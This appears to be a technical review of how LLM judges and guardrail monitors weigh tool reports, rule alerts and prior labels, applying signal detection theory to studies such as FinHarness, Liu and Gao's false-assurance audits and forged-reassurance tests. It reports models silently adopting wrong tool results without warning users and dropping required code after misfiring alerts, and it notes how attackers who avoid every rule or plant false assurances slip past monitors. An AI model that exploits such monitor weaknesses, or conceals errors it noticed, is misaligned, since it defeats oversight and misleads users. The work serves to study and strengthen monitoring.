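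A judge with d′ = 2 might score harmless cases at 0 on average and harmful cases at 2. A threshold of 1.0 then gives 15.9% false positives and 15.9% false negatives. Lowering it to 0.5 raises false positives to 30.9% and cuts false negatives to 6.7%. The judge flags more cases of both kinds, but is no better at telling them apart.

Any pair of error rates also implies a value of d′. Jia and colleagues' FinHarness labelled 20.0% of the steps in attack cases and 5.0% of the steps in legitimate cases UNSAFE, which implies a d′ of 0.80. If UNCERTAIN also counts as a flag, the shares rise to 61.5% and 31.4%, and d′ is 0.78. The two values of d′ are close, so the labels behave much like a strict and a lenient threshold on the same scale.

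InferAct, the adapted guardrail with the fewest successful attacks, labelled 61.9% of attack steps and 43.1% of legitimate steps UNSAFE, which gives a d′ of 0.48. It stopped attacks mostly by flagging many steps, including legitimate ones. A judge that had FinHarness's sensitivity and flagged 43.1% of legitimate steps would flag about 73% of attack steps. These d′ values are rough, and probably too low, because many steps in an attack case are harmless.

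A low threshold can be the right choice. Landy's formula for the best one, written in terms of costs, is

best threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(harmless cases ÷ harmful cases) × (cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a false negative)]

If d′ is 2, 1% of cases are harmful, and missed attacks and false alarms count equally, the best threshold is 3.3, and the judge misses 90% of attacks. If a missed attack counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold falls to 1.0.

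A designer can move the threshold by rewording the judge's instructions, so a list of fired rules that only moves the threshold has little value. Prompts seem to act mainly on the threshold. In *Represented but misread*, changes meant to bias the models' answers reliably moved the threshold in all 14 comparisons but d′ in only 3, and the average change in d′ was 0.10. The threshold can also move towards trust, as *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports for models that check work.

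A fired rule is more useful if it moves the judge's threshold in the right cases. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) used detection theory to analyse automated alarms paired with a person. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes the contingent-criterion model, in which the person needs less evidence to flag a case after an alarm and more when there is no alarm.

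Suppose a judge with d′ = 2 sees the FinHarness monitor's warnings, half the cases are harmful, false positives and false negatives are equally bad, and the judge's errors are unrelated to the monitor's. The judge's best threshold then drops from 1.0 to −0.44 after a warning and rises to 1.33 without one. Using these two thresholds lowers the overall false positive rate from 15.9% to 10.8% and the false negative rate from 15.9% to 13.0%, whereas moving a single threshold would lower one rate only by raising the other.

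In this example, false positives fall only because the judge raises its threshold when no rule fires. A judge that lowers its threshold after a warning and otherwise keeps it at 1.0 has 17.3% false positives and 8.4% false negatives. But raising the threshold to 1.33 when no rule fires helps an attacker who avoids every rule, like the fraudster who asked for 9,500 euros. Such an attacker gets past the judge 25% of the time instead of 16%. Telling the judge to ignore the absence of warnings therefore protects against these attackers, but gives up some of the possible reduction in false positives.

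The same warnings do harm if the judge merely defers to them, moving its verdict towards the tool's output whether or not that output is correct. In one of Bartlett and McCarley's models, the decision-maker tosses a coin whenever it disagrees with the aid. If the judge in the example did this with its monitor, counting silence as "safe", false negatives would double to 33%. False positives would fall to 9.3%, but d′ would drop from 2 to about 1.76. People usually adjust their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, and in *Leaving money on the table* they fell furthest short of the best strategy when the aids were most reliable.

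### When the rule and the judge make the same mistakes

A rule and a judge that read the same invoice will often be wrong together, since a large sum can alarm both. Suppose the judge has d′ = 2 and a structural score has d′ = 1, both with normal distributions of equal spread. Let r be the correlation between their scores within each group of cases, harmless or harmful. The best weighted sum of the two scores has a sensitivity of

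d′(best) = √[(2² + 1² − 2r × 2 × 1) ÷ (1 − r²)]

With r = 0, this is √5, or 2.24. At a threshold halfway between the groups, both error rates fall from 15.9% to 13.2%, so an informative, fully independent rule gives a modest gain.

With r = 0.5, the best sensitivity is 2.0, the same as the judge's alone, and the best weight for the structural score is zero. The score still partly separates harmful from harmless cases by itself, but it adds nothing for this judge because here it is a noisy copy of the judge's suspicion. This result matches the data-processing argument.

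A judge that gives the two scores equal weight does worse:

d′(equal) = (2 + 1) ÷ √[2(1 + r)]

This is 2.12 if the errors are independent, still better than the judge alone. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 1.73, and both error rates rise to 19.3%. The judge's evidence now counts twice, once from its own reading and once from the copy, which also adds noise. A judge given a score in its prompt has no explicit weights and usually doesn't know the correlation, so it could easily give the score too much weight.

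Above a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the structural score becomes negative. At 0.8, the best sensitivity is 2.24 again, but only if the judge treats a high structural score as a reason to discount part of its own suspicion. A careful reviewer might reason this way about the pump invoice. If the rules show that the alarm came only from a large sum and the word "today", and the reviewer's own unease came from the same two facts, the reviewer should give that unease less weight. A fired rule could therefore also reduce false positives, although a judge may not reason like this unless its instructions ask for it.

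### Telling the effects apart

An experimenter could run the same judge on the same cases with and without the list of fired rules, leaving everything else unchanged. The theory gives these expected patterns:

| What the judge does with the list | False positives and false negatives | Sensitivity | Where the change should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains useful evidence | Both can fall, or one can fall while the other stays the same | Rises | Mainly with rules that use facts missing from the prompt |
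| Only becomes more suspicious | False positives rise and false negatives fall | Stays the same | In harmful and harmless cases alike |
| Counts evidence twice | Both can rise | Falls | In harmless cases where a rule fired and harmful cases where none did |

Two control runs would help separate the explanations. In one, the experimenter replaces the list with an instruction to be more cautious. If the errors change in the same way, the list has probably only moved the threshold. In the other, the experimenter gives each case the list from a different case. If the judge becomes just as likely to flag a case, it is reacting to the presence of a list and not to its content. If the judge is double counting, it should react strongly to rules that repeat facts it already cites in its reasons when it has no list.

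The judge's sensitivity over all cases is more informative than how often it agrees with the rules. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy of tending to agree with an aid makes the threshold appear to move after an alarm, so one can't tell from agreement alone how the decision-maker used the alarm.

But d′ can be misleading if the two groups have different spreads. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested how well three language models tell correct facts from incorrect ones, using 168,000 trials, and found unequal spreads in all three. In the models trained to follow instructions, one spread was between 52% and 63% of the other. If harmless cases have 60% of the spread of harmful ones, lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 reduces the usual estimate of d′ by 0.2, even though the judge's evidence is unchanged. That drop is almost as large as the gain from the fully independent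 rule. Comparing false negatives at the same false-positive rate avoids the problem.

The predicted directions also deserve some caution. Before running their experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions, based partly on a theory of control systems. They tested 81, and 50 of those went in the predicted direction and 32 met the numerical target.

The expected effects are also small for a benchmark with 107 attacks. A fall in the false negative rate from 15.9% to 13.2% means 14 missed attacks instead of 17.

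## Experiments with true and false tool reports

How a judge treats a tool's report is hard to study in a working guardrail, because nobody knows in advance which reports are wrong. Liu and Gao avoided this problem by writing the analysis program themselves, so they knew which of its notes they had falsified. Their judges read one function at a time and answered VULNERABLE or SAFE. The code, task and model stayed the same while the notes changed, so a consistent change in the verdicts must come from the notes.

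### One function with true and false notes

The functions come from PrimeVul, a public collection of security fixes in open-source software. Each pair contains a function before and after its fix. A good judge flags only the first version, while a judge that flags everything gets half the answers right. A false negative is a vulnerable function that the judge calls safe, and a false positive is a patched function that it calls vulnerable.

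Liu and Gao's program lists the risky operations in a function, such as reading from an array or freeing memory. For each one, it prints the conditions that hold on every path to the operation, which serve as assurances. If the function leaves something unprotected, the program also prints a concern, which serves as an alarm.

In one pair, from the media software gpac, the vulnerable version doesn't check whether a number called pps_id is negative before using it in a memory access. The fix extends the check on line 11 to reject negative numbers. In substance, the possible notes are:

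| Version | True note | False note |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Alarm: nothing guarantees that pps_id is at least 0 | Assurance: "pps_id >= 0 is checked before this access (line 12)" |
| Patched | Assurance: pps_id is between 0 and 255 | Alarm: nothing guarantees that pps_id is at least 0 |

Line 12 contains only "return -1;", so a judge that looks at it can tell that the assurance is false. The alarm is the same in both rows but is true only before the fix.

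Liu and Gao used six conditions: no notes, all the true notes, only the true notes about operations near the fix, only true notes that raise concerns about other operations, false assurances, and false alarms. In their main set of 187 pairs, they could construct false assurances for 83 vulnerable functions and false alarms for 97 patched ones. They used three more sets: 192 pairs for replication, 237 for developing better ways to present the notes, and 300 for a final test. In all, the study covers 916 pairs, eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, and 16,572 audits.

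The prompt told the judge that the analysis was exact for the function's code. A more cautious prompt would not have given the models this reason to trust a false assurance. But the same sentence also introduced the false alarms, so it can't by itself explain why the models treated false assurances and false alarms differently.

### How the comparison works

Comparing false notes with no notes would mix two effects, because notes of any kind direct the judge's attention to particular lines. Liu and Gao therefore compare false notes with true notes about the same operations in the same function. They then calculate how far the false notes pull the verdicts in their own direction:

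assurance shift = P(SAFE | false assurances) − P(SAFE | true notes)

alarm shift = P(VULNERABLE | false alarms) − P(VULNERABLE | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

P(SAFE | false assurances) is the share of functions the judge calls safe when its notes contain false assurances. The first formula uses vulnerable functions and the second uses patched ones. A shift is positive if the verdicts moved towards the false note and negative if they moved away from it. A judge that follows assurances and alarms equally has an asymmetry of 0.

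Accuracy alone can make a judge look more resistant than it is. If a judge already flags 95% of patched functions, a false alarm can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points. Reporting the shifts separately makes this limit easier to see but doesn't remove it, so the size of the asymmetry still depends on how often the judge flagged functions before it saw a tool report.

### Effects on false negatives and false positives

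True notes hardly improved accuracy. Showing all of them raised it by 0.02 in both configurations that Liu and Gao tested this way, and the 95% confidence interval for deepseek-chat ran from −0.03 to +0.07. Notes about the operations near the fix raised it by 0.06 and 0.04, but neither gain was statistically significant. This fits the data-processing argument, since the program computes its notes from code that the judge can already read. In a preliminary study, Liu and Gao had checked 337 statements by deepseek-chat about the structure of short programs and found no errors, so there was little for such notes to correct.

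Relevant true notes did help one judge that flagged most functions, DeepSeek's flash model with reasoning switched on. They cut its false positive rate by 13 percentage points (p = 0.036). Its detection rate for vulnerable functions fell by 4 points, which could be due to chance.

False notes had larger effects. The table shows the accuracies of the first four configurations as error rates, counting an answer without a verdict as an error.

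| Model | False negatives: true notes → false assurances | False positives: true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 25% → 36% | 33% → 21% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 13% → 10% | 63% → 45% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 3% → 17% | 71% → 68% |
| qwen-plus | 12% → 13% | 69% → 61% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed 30 of 83 vulnerable functions instead of 21, so its detection rate fell from 0.75 to 0.64 (p = 0.012). With false alarms, it wrongly flagged 14 of 67 patched functions instead of 22, so its accuracy on them rose from 0.67 to 0.79 (p = 0.008). The larger deepseek-v4-pro also seems to have relied on the false assurances, but Liu and Gao tested it on only 29 of these functions, too few to be sure.

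Surprisingly, false alarms reduced false positives, and the model's answers suggest why. Given a note that a check was missing, the model usually went to the line, found the check and cleared the function, but given a note that a check existed, it tended to repeat the claim and move on. deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

Liu and Gao devised their measure after seeing these results, so they fixed a hypothesis and an analysis script before testing seven more models. They published this record only after collecting the data, so outsiders cannot confirm its date. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24). On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards SAFE, and false alarms moved them 6 points away from VULNERABLE. Detection fell by 19 points for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max.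 False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

The other three new models showed no significant loss of detection. Of these, kimi-k2.6 was the only new model without a positive asymmetry. It flagged 79% of functions even with true notes and classified only 22% of the patched ones correctly, so its resistance to false assurances came with a very high false-positive rate. The flash model with reasoning and qwen-plus were also heavily biased towards answering VULNERABLE.

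False assurances hardly affected qwen-plus's detection on the main set, but on the final test set they cut it from 0.89 to 0.78 (p = 0.005). The 6-point drop for deepseek-chat on the test set was not significant. When Liu and Gao pooled the sets, which they had not planned to do, both models lost 8 points. A designer who tests judges on one small set could therefore easily misjudge which model resists false assurances.

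On vulnerable functions, Liu and Gao replaced the correct alarm in the true notes with a false assurance, so the 11-point loss could have occurred because the assurance misled the judge or because the judge no longer had the alarm. Relevant true notes had raised deepseek-chat's detection by about 6 points over a baseline with no notes, so the false assurances may have left it only about 5 points below that baseline. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons cover somewhat different functions.

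The study also can't show whether a false alarm about one line would make a judge miss a real vulnerability on another, because false alarms appeared only in patched functions.

### Noticing a false claim and checking it

False assurances may be harder to refute than false alarms, because the model has to establish that a check is missing rather than find one that exists. To test whether this explains the asymmetry, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the claims in a separate prompt and asked it to check each one against the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually recognise a false assurance when asked, but often didn't check during the audits. False assurances were still somewhat harder to refute. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim for 48 patched functions but only 36 vulnerable ones.

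In the same test, the model wrongly refuted 45% of the true alarms but only 2% of the true assurances. Its resistance to false alarms is therefore partly a general tendency to reject alarms. In a guardrail, this tendency would reduce false positives when the rules are wrong, but it could also lead the judge to dismiss a correct warning.

qwen-plus behaved differently from the DeepSeek models. It disputed 45% of the false assurances and 36% of the false alarms. When it disputed an assurance, its verdict was right in 35 of 37 cases, but when it disputed an alarm, it still called the patched function vulnerable in 14 of 35. An explanation that disagrees with a rule is therefore no proof that the verdict does.

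### Eight ways of presenting the notes

Liu and Gao then looked for a way to present the notes that would make the judge check assurances without losing the benefit of true notes. The results below show how each presentation changed deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions, compared with the ordinary presentation, when the notes contained false assurances.

| Presentation | Change in detection, in percentage points |
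|---|---|
| Tell the judge to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 on the main set |
| Remove all assurances and keep the alarms | No effect on the main set |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | +18 on the main set, +8 in the replication |
| Print the source line next to each citation | No effect on the main set |
| Check the claims in a separate call and withhold the refuted ones | +6 on the development set |
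| Check them separately and show the refuted ones as contradicted | +13 on the development set, +12 on the test set |
| Have the judge decide without notes, then reconsider with them | +5 on the development set |
| Combine the early decision with separately checked notes | +6 on the development set |

A test on new functions did not confirm the benefit of rewording the assurances. In the first test, deepseek-chat found 16 more vulnerable functions with the new wording and missed one it had found before (p = 0.001 after correcting for the number of presentations tested). On 66 new vulnerable functions, it gained 10 and lost 5, which could be chance (p = 0.30). In the first test, Liu and Gao had chosen the best of four presentations on the same functions they used to measure it, which tends to exaggerate its advantage. An engineer who tries several wordings of a guardrail prompt on one benchmark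 and keeps the best can overestimate its benefit in the same way.

They then compared the last four presentations on a separate development set and tested only the best one on the 300 unseen pairs. In that version, a first call to the model checks every claim against the code and labels it confirmed, refuted or unclear. The judge then reads the confirmed and unclear claims, followed by a list of the refuted ones. deepseek-chat's detection rose from 0.54 to 0.66 (p = 0.002), and its accuracy with true notes did not change. qwen-plus's detection rose from 0.78 to 0.84 (p = 0.13) and its detection with true notes fell by 5 points, but neither change was significant. Separate checking therefore has good support for deepseek-chat and weak support for qwen-plus, and it doubles the number of calls.

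Printing the contradicting source line next to the false assurance had no effect on the judge. A guardrail is therefore less likely to correct a false "bank details verified" simply by adding the supplier's record to the prompt. The judge, or another component, has to compare the record with the claim.

Removing the assurances had no effect either. In the false-assurance condition, this deleted the false statements and left a list of operations with no concerns, yet the judge missed as many vulnerabilities as before. Such a list may mislead the judge almost as much as an explicit guarantee, or most of the drop in detection may have come from removing the correct alarm. Liu and Gao's results don't separate these explanations. If the first is right, a prompt that lists a guardrail's rules with a 0 beside each could mislead the judge without containing any false statement.

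Assurances can be useful when they are true. Removing them from the relevant true notes lowered deepseek-chat's detection by 10 points (p = 0.021). A list of conditions that hold may help a reader notice the one that is missing. For the supplier payment, "the supplier lookup ran, and no rule compared the account numbers" might help in this way, but the word "safe" would not.

### How far this carries over to guardrail rules

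The models checked alarms, and false alarms did not increase false positives. Guardrail rules mostly raise alarms and seldom report that something is safe, so these results seem at first to favour showing their scores to the judge. Pipelines that ask a judge to review a tool's alerts also depend on the judge checking them.

But a fired rule is rarely false in the way Liu and Gao's alarms were. The pump invoice does contain the large sum and the urgent word that triggered the rules, and the alarm is wrong only because the payment is legitimate. A judge that looks for the large sum will find it, so the same check that cleared the patched functions would confirm this alarm. The judge has to look in the contract for a reason to clear the payment.

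The condition closest to such a rule gave the judge true notes that raised concerns about operations away from the fix. These concerns had nothing to do with the defect, and they changed accuracy by 0.00 and +0.01 in the two configurations tested. This is mildly reassuring, but the combined accuracy can't rule out a lower threshold and more false positives. Vulnerable and patched functions were about equally common, so accuracy would have stayed the same if the notes had made the judge flag 10% more of both.

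The alarm's specificity probably matters too. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested bare labels from an earlier analysis and found that they changed detection and false positives by similar amounts. A judge can check a named rule and the value that triggered it, much as it could check Liu and Gao's notes, but a total score of 0.7 is more like a bare label.

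The task also helped the judges. Liu and Gao asked them to reason step by step and cite line numbers, and in the main set they could refute every false note by reading a function of at most 150 lines. A guardrail judge that must quickly return one word, or whose prompt omits the contract, has less chance to discover that an alarm is false.

Telling the judge to work through the fired rules one by one could cause a different problem, false negatives. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs, deepseek-chat judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without notes and in 11 with them. When Liu and Gao presented the notes as a checklist, the number fell to 5 or 6 because the model called more functions safe after working through the list. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a judge may treat the fired rules as a complete list of what could be wrong. A benchmark could measure the risk of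 false negatives. People make a similar error when they miss problems that an automated aid did not flag.

The finding about assurances applies more directly, for example when a sanctions service returns "no match" or another program marks an invoice as approved. Ordinary code can often check such an assurance at lower cost than a second call to a language model, for instance by testing whether the sanctions request ran for this supplier and returned that answer. Alarms need more care, because the model in Liu and Gao's checking step rejected 45% of the true ones. A guardrail that deleted every alarm its checker refuted could lose correct warnings before the judge saw them.

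### When the model must act on the alert

Models that write code react very differently to alerts that don't suit their task. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep, which matches known insecure patterns, after each line a model wrote. When a rule fired, their software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert and a recommended fix to the user's message, and let the model continue. They prompted the model to follow the recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task.

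On BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, the most frequent alert conflicted with the task. Each server has to accept connections from outside its container, and a Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. The rule fired in 83 cases where the same model had written a working program without guidance. When given the alerts, the models removed the required setting in 79 of those cases. The share of working applications from the strongest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. Successful attacks on its applications also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, partly because attackers can't reach a server that accepts no outside connections. In guardrail terms, this was a false positive that stopped legitimate work and made the safety figures look better.

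When Liu and Gao tested the same model as an auditor, it disputed 75% of the false alarms. The two studies don't establish that models are more likely to question alerts when judging than when acting, because the studies differ in other ways and neither gave the same alert to one model in both roles.

The Semgrep alert correctly reported that the server accepted outside connections, and only its recommendation was wrong for this task. That makes it more like the rule that fires on a large payment than a false note about a missing check. If the alert's accuracy explains the difference, guardrail judges may defer to their rules more than Liu and Gao's results suggest.

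The software also pressured the model by deleting the flagged line each time the model wrote it. After five deletions, it let the model finish the program without the analyser. Even so, the models sometimes kept the flagged behaviour. Another rule flags web requests to addresses that the program works out while running, which many of the tasks require, and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash kept these requests in 53.4% of cases.

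The form of the alert also made a large difference. In a second version, Lunghi and colleagues inserted Semgrep's message as a code comment, without the recommended fix. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on BaxBench, Semgrep then flagged 35.3% of the finished applications, about the same as the 34.1% without guidance, and 68.3% of the applications worked. Semgrep flagged only 3.6% when the alert and recommendation were in the user's message. The two weaker models did respond to the comments, so this result doesn't hold for every model. Still, a list of facts such as "amount over limit" is probably safer for legitimate work than one that adds "reject this payment".

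The alerts in Lunghi and colleagues' study were also poor evidence that code was vulnerable. Of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's working BaxBench applications, 41.0% were open to attack, and the share was 38.6% among those that were flagged. On RiskyPy, a benchmark built from tasks on which analysers raise alerts, the alerts still raised the model's share of working and secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%. In a control, the model criticised and revised its own code without any analyser and reached 63.5%, though this used far more computing. Much of the benefit may therefore come from prompting the model to think about security again.

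*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly that a model can notice an error and still act on it. The researchers gave 14 models falsified results from web searches, other models and a program for running calculations. In the arithmetic runs where two of Alibaba's reasoning models reported the wrong number, the models mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time, and their reasoning contained the right number 64% to 73% of the time. They almost never warned the users.

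How the false result reached the model mattered in arithmetic but not in web search. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when a tool they had called returned them, but only 1.8% when the same output was in the user's message. For web search, the shares were 75.4% and 77.4%. The set-ups also differed in whether the model could call tools, which may have affected the comparison. The results suggest that a judge may reject a rule's wrong output if it can recompute the result from the prompt, such as whether a sum exceeds a limit, but may accept a false fact about the outside world however it is presented.

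Yang and colleagues had modest success with instructing the models to verify conflicting results through further tool calls. This lowered adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% in arithmetic and from 75.4% to 70.0% in search, and hardly changed accuracy with correct results. Liu and Gao's most promising instruction failed to replicate, but their judges had no tools for checking anything, so the two findings are compatible. An instruction may help more if the judge can look up the supplier's record itself.

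Stating a source's reliability had less effect. The models adopted 71.5% of the false search results when a label gave the source a reliability of 0.10, and 73.7% when it gave 0.95. This weakens the case for printing a rule's track record beside it, at least for a judge without special training.

More capable models may still adopt false tool results. In a smaller search test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted roughly half of the plausible false results. These models replaced their own correct answers in 33% to 40% of cases. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a neural network that classifies items in a network of linked documents, and the agents built on stronger models deferred to it more completely. In Yang and colleagues' main tests, by contrast, larger models generally adopted fewer false results, though not with every tool.

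In a design like FinHarness, the agent also reads warnings, so its response to them matters as well as the judge's decision. FinHarness's agent sometimes correctly went ahead after an uncertain warning, but those warnings neither prescribed a fix nor deleted the agent's work. An agent that obeys warnings too readily would turn down honest customers even if the judge weighed the rules perfectly. A test of shown scores should therefore count legitimate cases the judge blocks separately from those the agent abandons after reading the warning.

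## Numbers, labels and other context placed before a judge

A structural score of 0.7 or the bare word "unsafe" gives the judge nothing to look up, unlike the notes in Liu and Gao's experiments. The judge can only shift its verdict towards such a cue or disregard it, and several experiments measure the size of that shift.

### A low score from an earlier review

Kapetanovic and colleagues used 20 texts, five each for summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote them to be competent but not outstanding, and every judge read the same texts in every condition. The judges rated the texts from 0 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

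In the first condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. The second added a statement that the text was a revision. The third also included an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a random prior score below 4. The researchers ran every combination of model, text and condition 100 times at each of four temperatures. That made 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a valid rating. The table compares the third condition with the first.

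| Judge | Change in mean rating | Change in acceptance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in ratings is statistically clear for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, and the two increases in acceptance could be chance. A larger fall in ratings doesn't always come with a larger fall in acceptance, because a small shift matters most when a text is already close to the pass mark. Gemma's ratings fell by less than a tenth of a point and Llama 3.2 3B's by more than three times as much, yet the number of texts accepted fell by a larger proportion for Gemma.

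The very large number of calls makes the averages precise for these 20 texts, but provides little evidence about other texts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 95% interval runs from −1.14 to −0.25. The lost acceptances look like false positives, but any effect on false negatives can't be measured because all the texts were of moderate to good quality, with no bad ones that a low prior score could have helped a judge reject.

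### Does the value matter, or only its presence?

A rule's magnitude can convey how serious the alarm is if the judge responds to the size of the number, but if the judge responds only to the presence of a number, a magnitude of 0.40 will make it as likely to find a problem as one of 0.85.

Kapetanovic and colleagues examined the probabilities GPT-4.1 assigned to each possible first digit of its rating, using a creative-writing text on which the model had shown a strong effect. Without the added block, the digit 5 had a probability of 0.926 and the digit 4 had 0.074. With the block, the probability of 4 was almost exactly 1, whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The mean rating was 5.00 without any note, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full block.

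The presence-only pattern did not hold for a second text, a summary, even with the same judge. The summary's rating rose by 0.267 for every extra point of prior score. A straight line with that slope gives a rating of about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and about 4.2 after 3.9, compared with a mean of 4.245 without the block. So a prior score just below the pass mark hardly changed the rating, while a very low one lowered it by most of a point.

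The other models add little evidence. Llama 3.2 3B showed the pattern weakly, with its mean rating dropping by 0.12. The two larger Llama models barely reacted to the block, so the fact that their ratings stayed flat as its value changed can't distinguish an effect of the block's presence from no effect. The block also contained the attempt number, and no control run replaced the score with an irrelevant number. GPT-4.1 was therefore reacting to the whole block on the first text, and the score may have been only part of the reason.

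This evidence is too limited to show that magnitudes have no effect on a judge's verdicts, but it weakens the case for printing them. Deleting them loses nothing if they have no effect, and if they do have one, the verdicts depend partly on numbers that, in a system like FinHarness, the designers chose by hand. A designer can test for an effect with little effort by swapping the magnitudes among the fired rules and checking whether the verdicts change.

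### A wrong label on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels on 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, built on Llama 3 8B, had got 219 right and 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 then judged the same messages.

GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the 222 errors (21.62%) when it didn't see the classifier's label and 25 (11.26%) when it did. The revision note alone made no real difference. For the 219 messages that the classifier had got right, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a randomly assigned wrong label. Its accuracy on these messages fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. GPT-4.1 switched to the assigned wrong label on 17 (10.18%) of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a label.

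In the first group, showing the wrong label suppressed about half of the corrections GPT-4.1 would have made without it, which shows the danger of counting a mistake twice. But even with the label hidden, GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's exact mistake on 65.77% of those messages, so the two models were not independent. A designer who hides the scores to get an independent second opinion may still get a judge that fails on many of the same cases.

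These experiments showed the judge information that was deliberately random or wrong, so they test its independence, not whether an informative verdict would help it. In a working system, the 219 correctly classified messages would carry correct labels, but Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test that case.

Without labels, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 messages. Showing it the classifier's actual labels would lose 23 corrections, so to match that total, its accuracy on the 219 messages the classifier labelled correctly would have to rise from 76% to 87%. In the first group, showing a label raised agreement with it by about 16 points. If correct labels had the same effect here, accuracy on the 219 would reach about 92%, and the total would rise to about 226. Labels from a classifier that is wrong half the time might therefore slightly improve overall accuracy while halving the number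 of corrections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which errors remain, and the published accuracies don't show how many prohibited messages got through because they combine three classes.

### Telling the judge to disregard the cue

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt with GPT-4.1, on the summary and on the messages. One was a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. The other was an instruction to the judge to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before answering. The last two columns below give the totals for all 441 messages.

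| Prompt | Change in the summary's rating when the block is present | Messages judged correctly without a label | Messages judged correctly with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.43 | 215 | 175 |
| Step by step | −0.63 | 231 | 187 |
| Warning | −0.46 | 229 | 213 |

The warning didn't reduce the shift in the summary's rating, although the shift no longer depended on the size of the prior score. The warning worked much better on the messages, where it reduced the number of correct judgements lost from 40 to 16. Among the 219 messages that the classifier had got right, accuracy was 74.43% with and without the wrong label. The numerical test used only one text, so the difference in the warning's effect may come from that text rather than from a general difference between ratings and labels.

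Reasoning step by step made the numerical shift larger and left the loss on the messages about the same, at 44. It increased the number of corrected errors but made GPT-4.1 less accurate on messages that the classifier had got right. Writing more before the verdict doesn't reliably help in other settings either. When Kumar and colleagues had a judge restate the source before checking summaries against it, accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, although most of the restatements were faithful.

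The effect of a warning also varies between models. Shahriar and colleagues surrounded vulnerable code with forged reassurances: a respected author, a remark that false alarms cause delays, and a list of security checks the code had supposedly passed. They measured the share of previously detected vulnerabilities that each model now called safe. A detailed warning that the code's submitter might have written these reassurances cut that share from 45.5% to 5.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 33.1% to 8.9% for GPT-5.2. The share fell only from 92.9% to 88.5% for LLaMA 4, and it rose from 15.8% to 24.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

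Telling the judge to disregard the fired rules is also a poor fit for a guardrail that prints them. If the judge should disregard the rules, leaving them out is simpler and safer. A designer who shows them wants the judge to use them where they are relevant and reject them where they mislead, and an instruction to disregard them can't achieve both.

### Earlier verdicts on code

An experiment needs both harmful and harmless cases to show whether a label improves a judge or only makes it more suspicious. Shahriar and colleagues used 435 vulnerable functions and their 435 harmless counterparts from PrimeVul, which Liu and Gao also used. Eight models read each function after a neutral instruction, and again after a sentence stating that an automated security analysis had marked it SAFE or VULNERABLE. The models answered yes or no, with at most ten words of explanation.

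Changing the label from SAFE to VULNERABLE raised LLaMA 3.3's detection rate by 41 percentage points and its false positive rate by 45. The increases were 28 and 32 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 4 and 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study also varied the stated author of the code and the stated purpose of the review. Across all 48 combinations of model, cue and wording, each one-point rise in the detection rate came with a 0.994-point rise in the false positive rate, and the correlation between the two was 0.965.

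Claude Sonnet 4.6's sensitivity (d′), calculated from its rates, was 0.27 with the neutral instruction, 0.25 with SAFE and 0.26 with VULNERABLE. The labels shifted its criterion a lot but barely changed its sensitivity.

There was very little sensitivity to lose, however. Under the neutral instruction, LLaMA 4 flagged 91.3% of the vulnerable functions and 90.8% of the harmless ones, which is barely better than chance. In Liu and Gao's tests, deepseek-chat had a d′ of roughly 1.1 when it reasoned step by step about shorter functions with true notes. A judge that can hardly tell two cases apart has little to weigh against a label, so the shifts might be smaller in a guardrail whose judge performs well.

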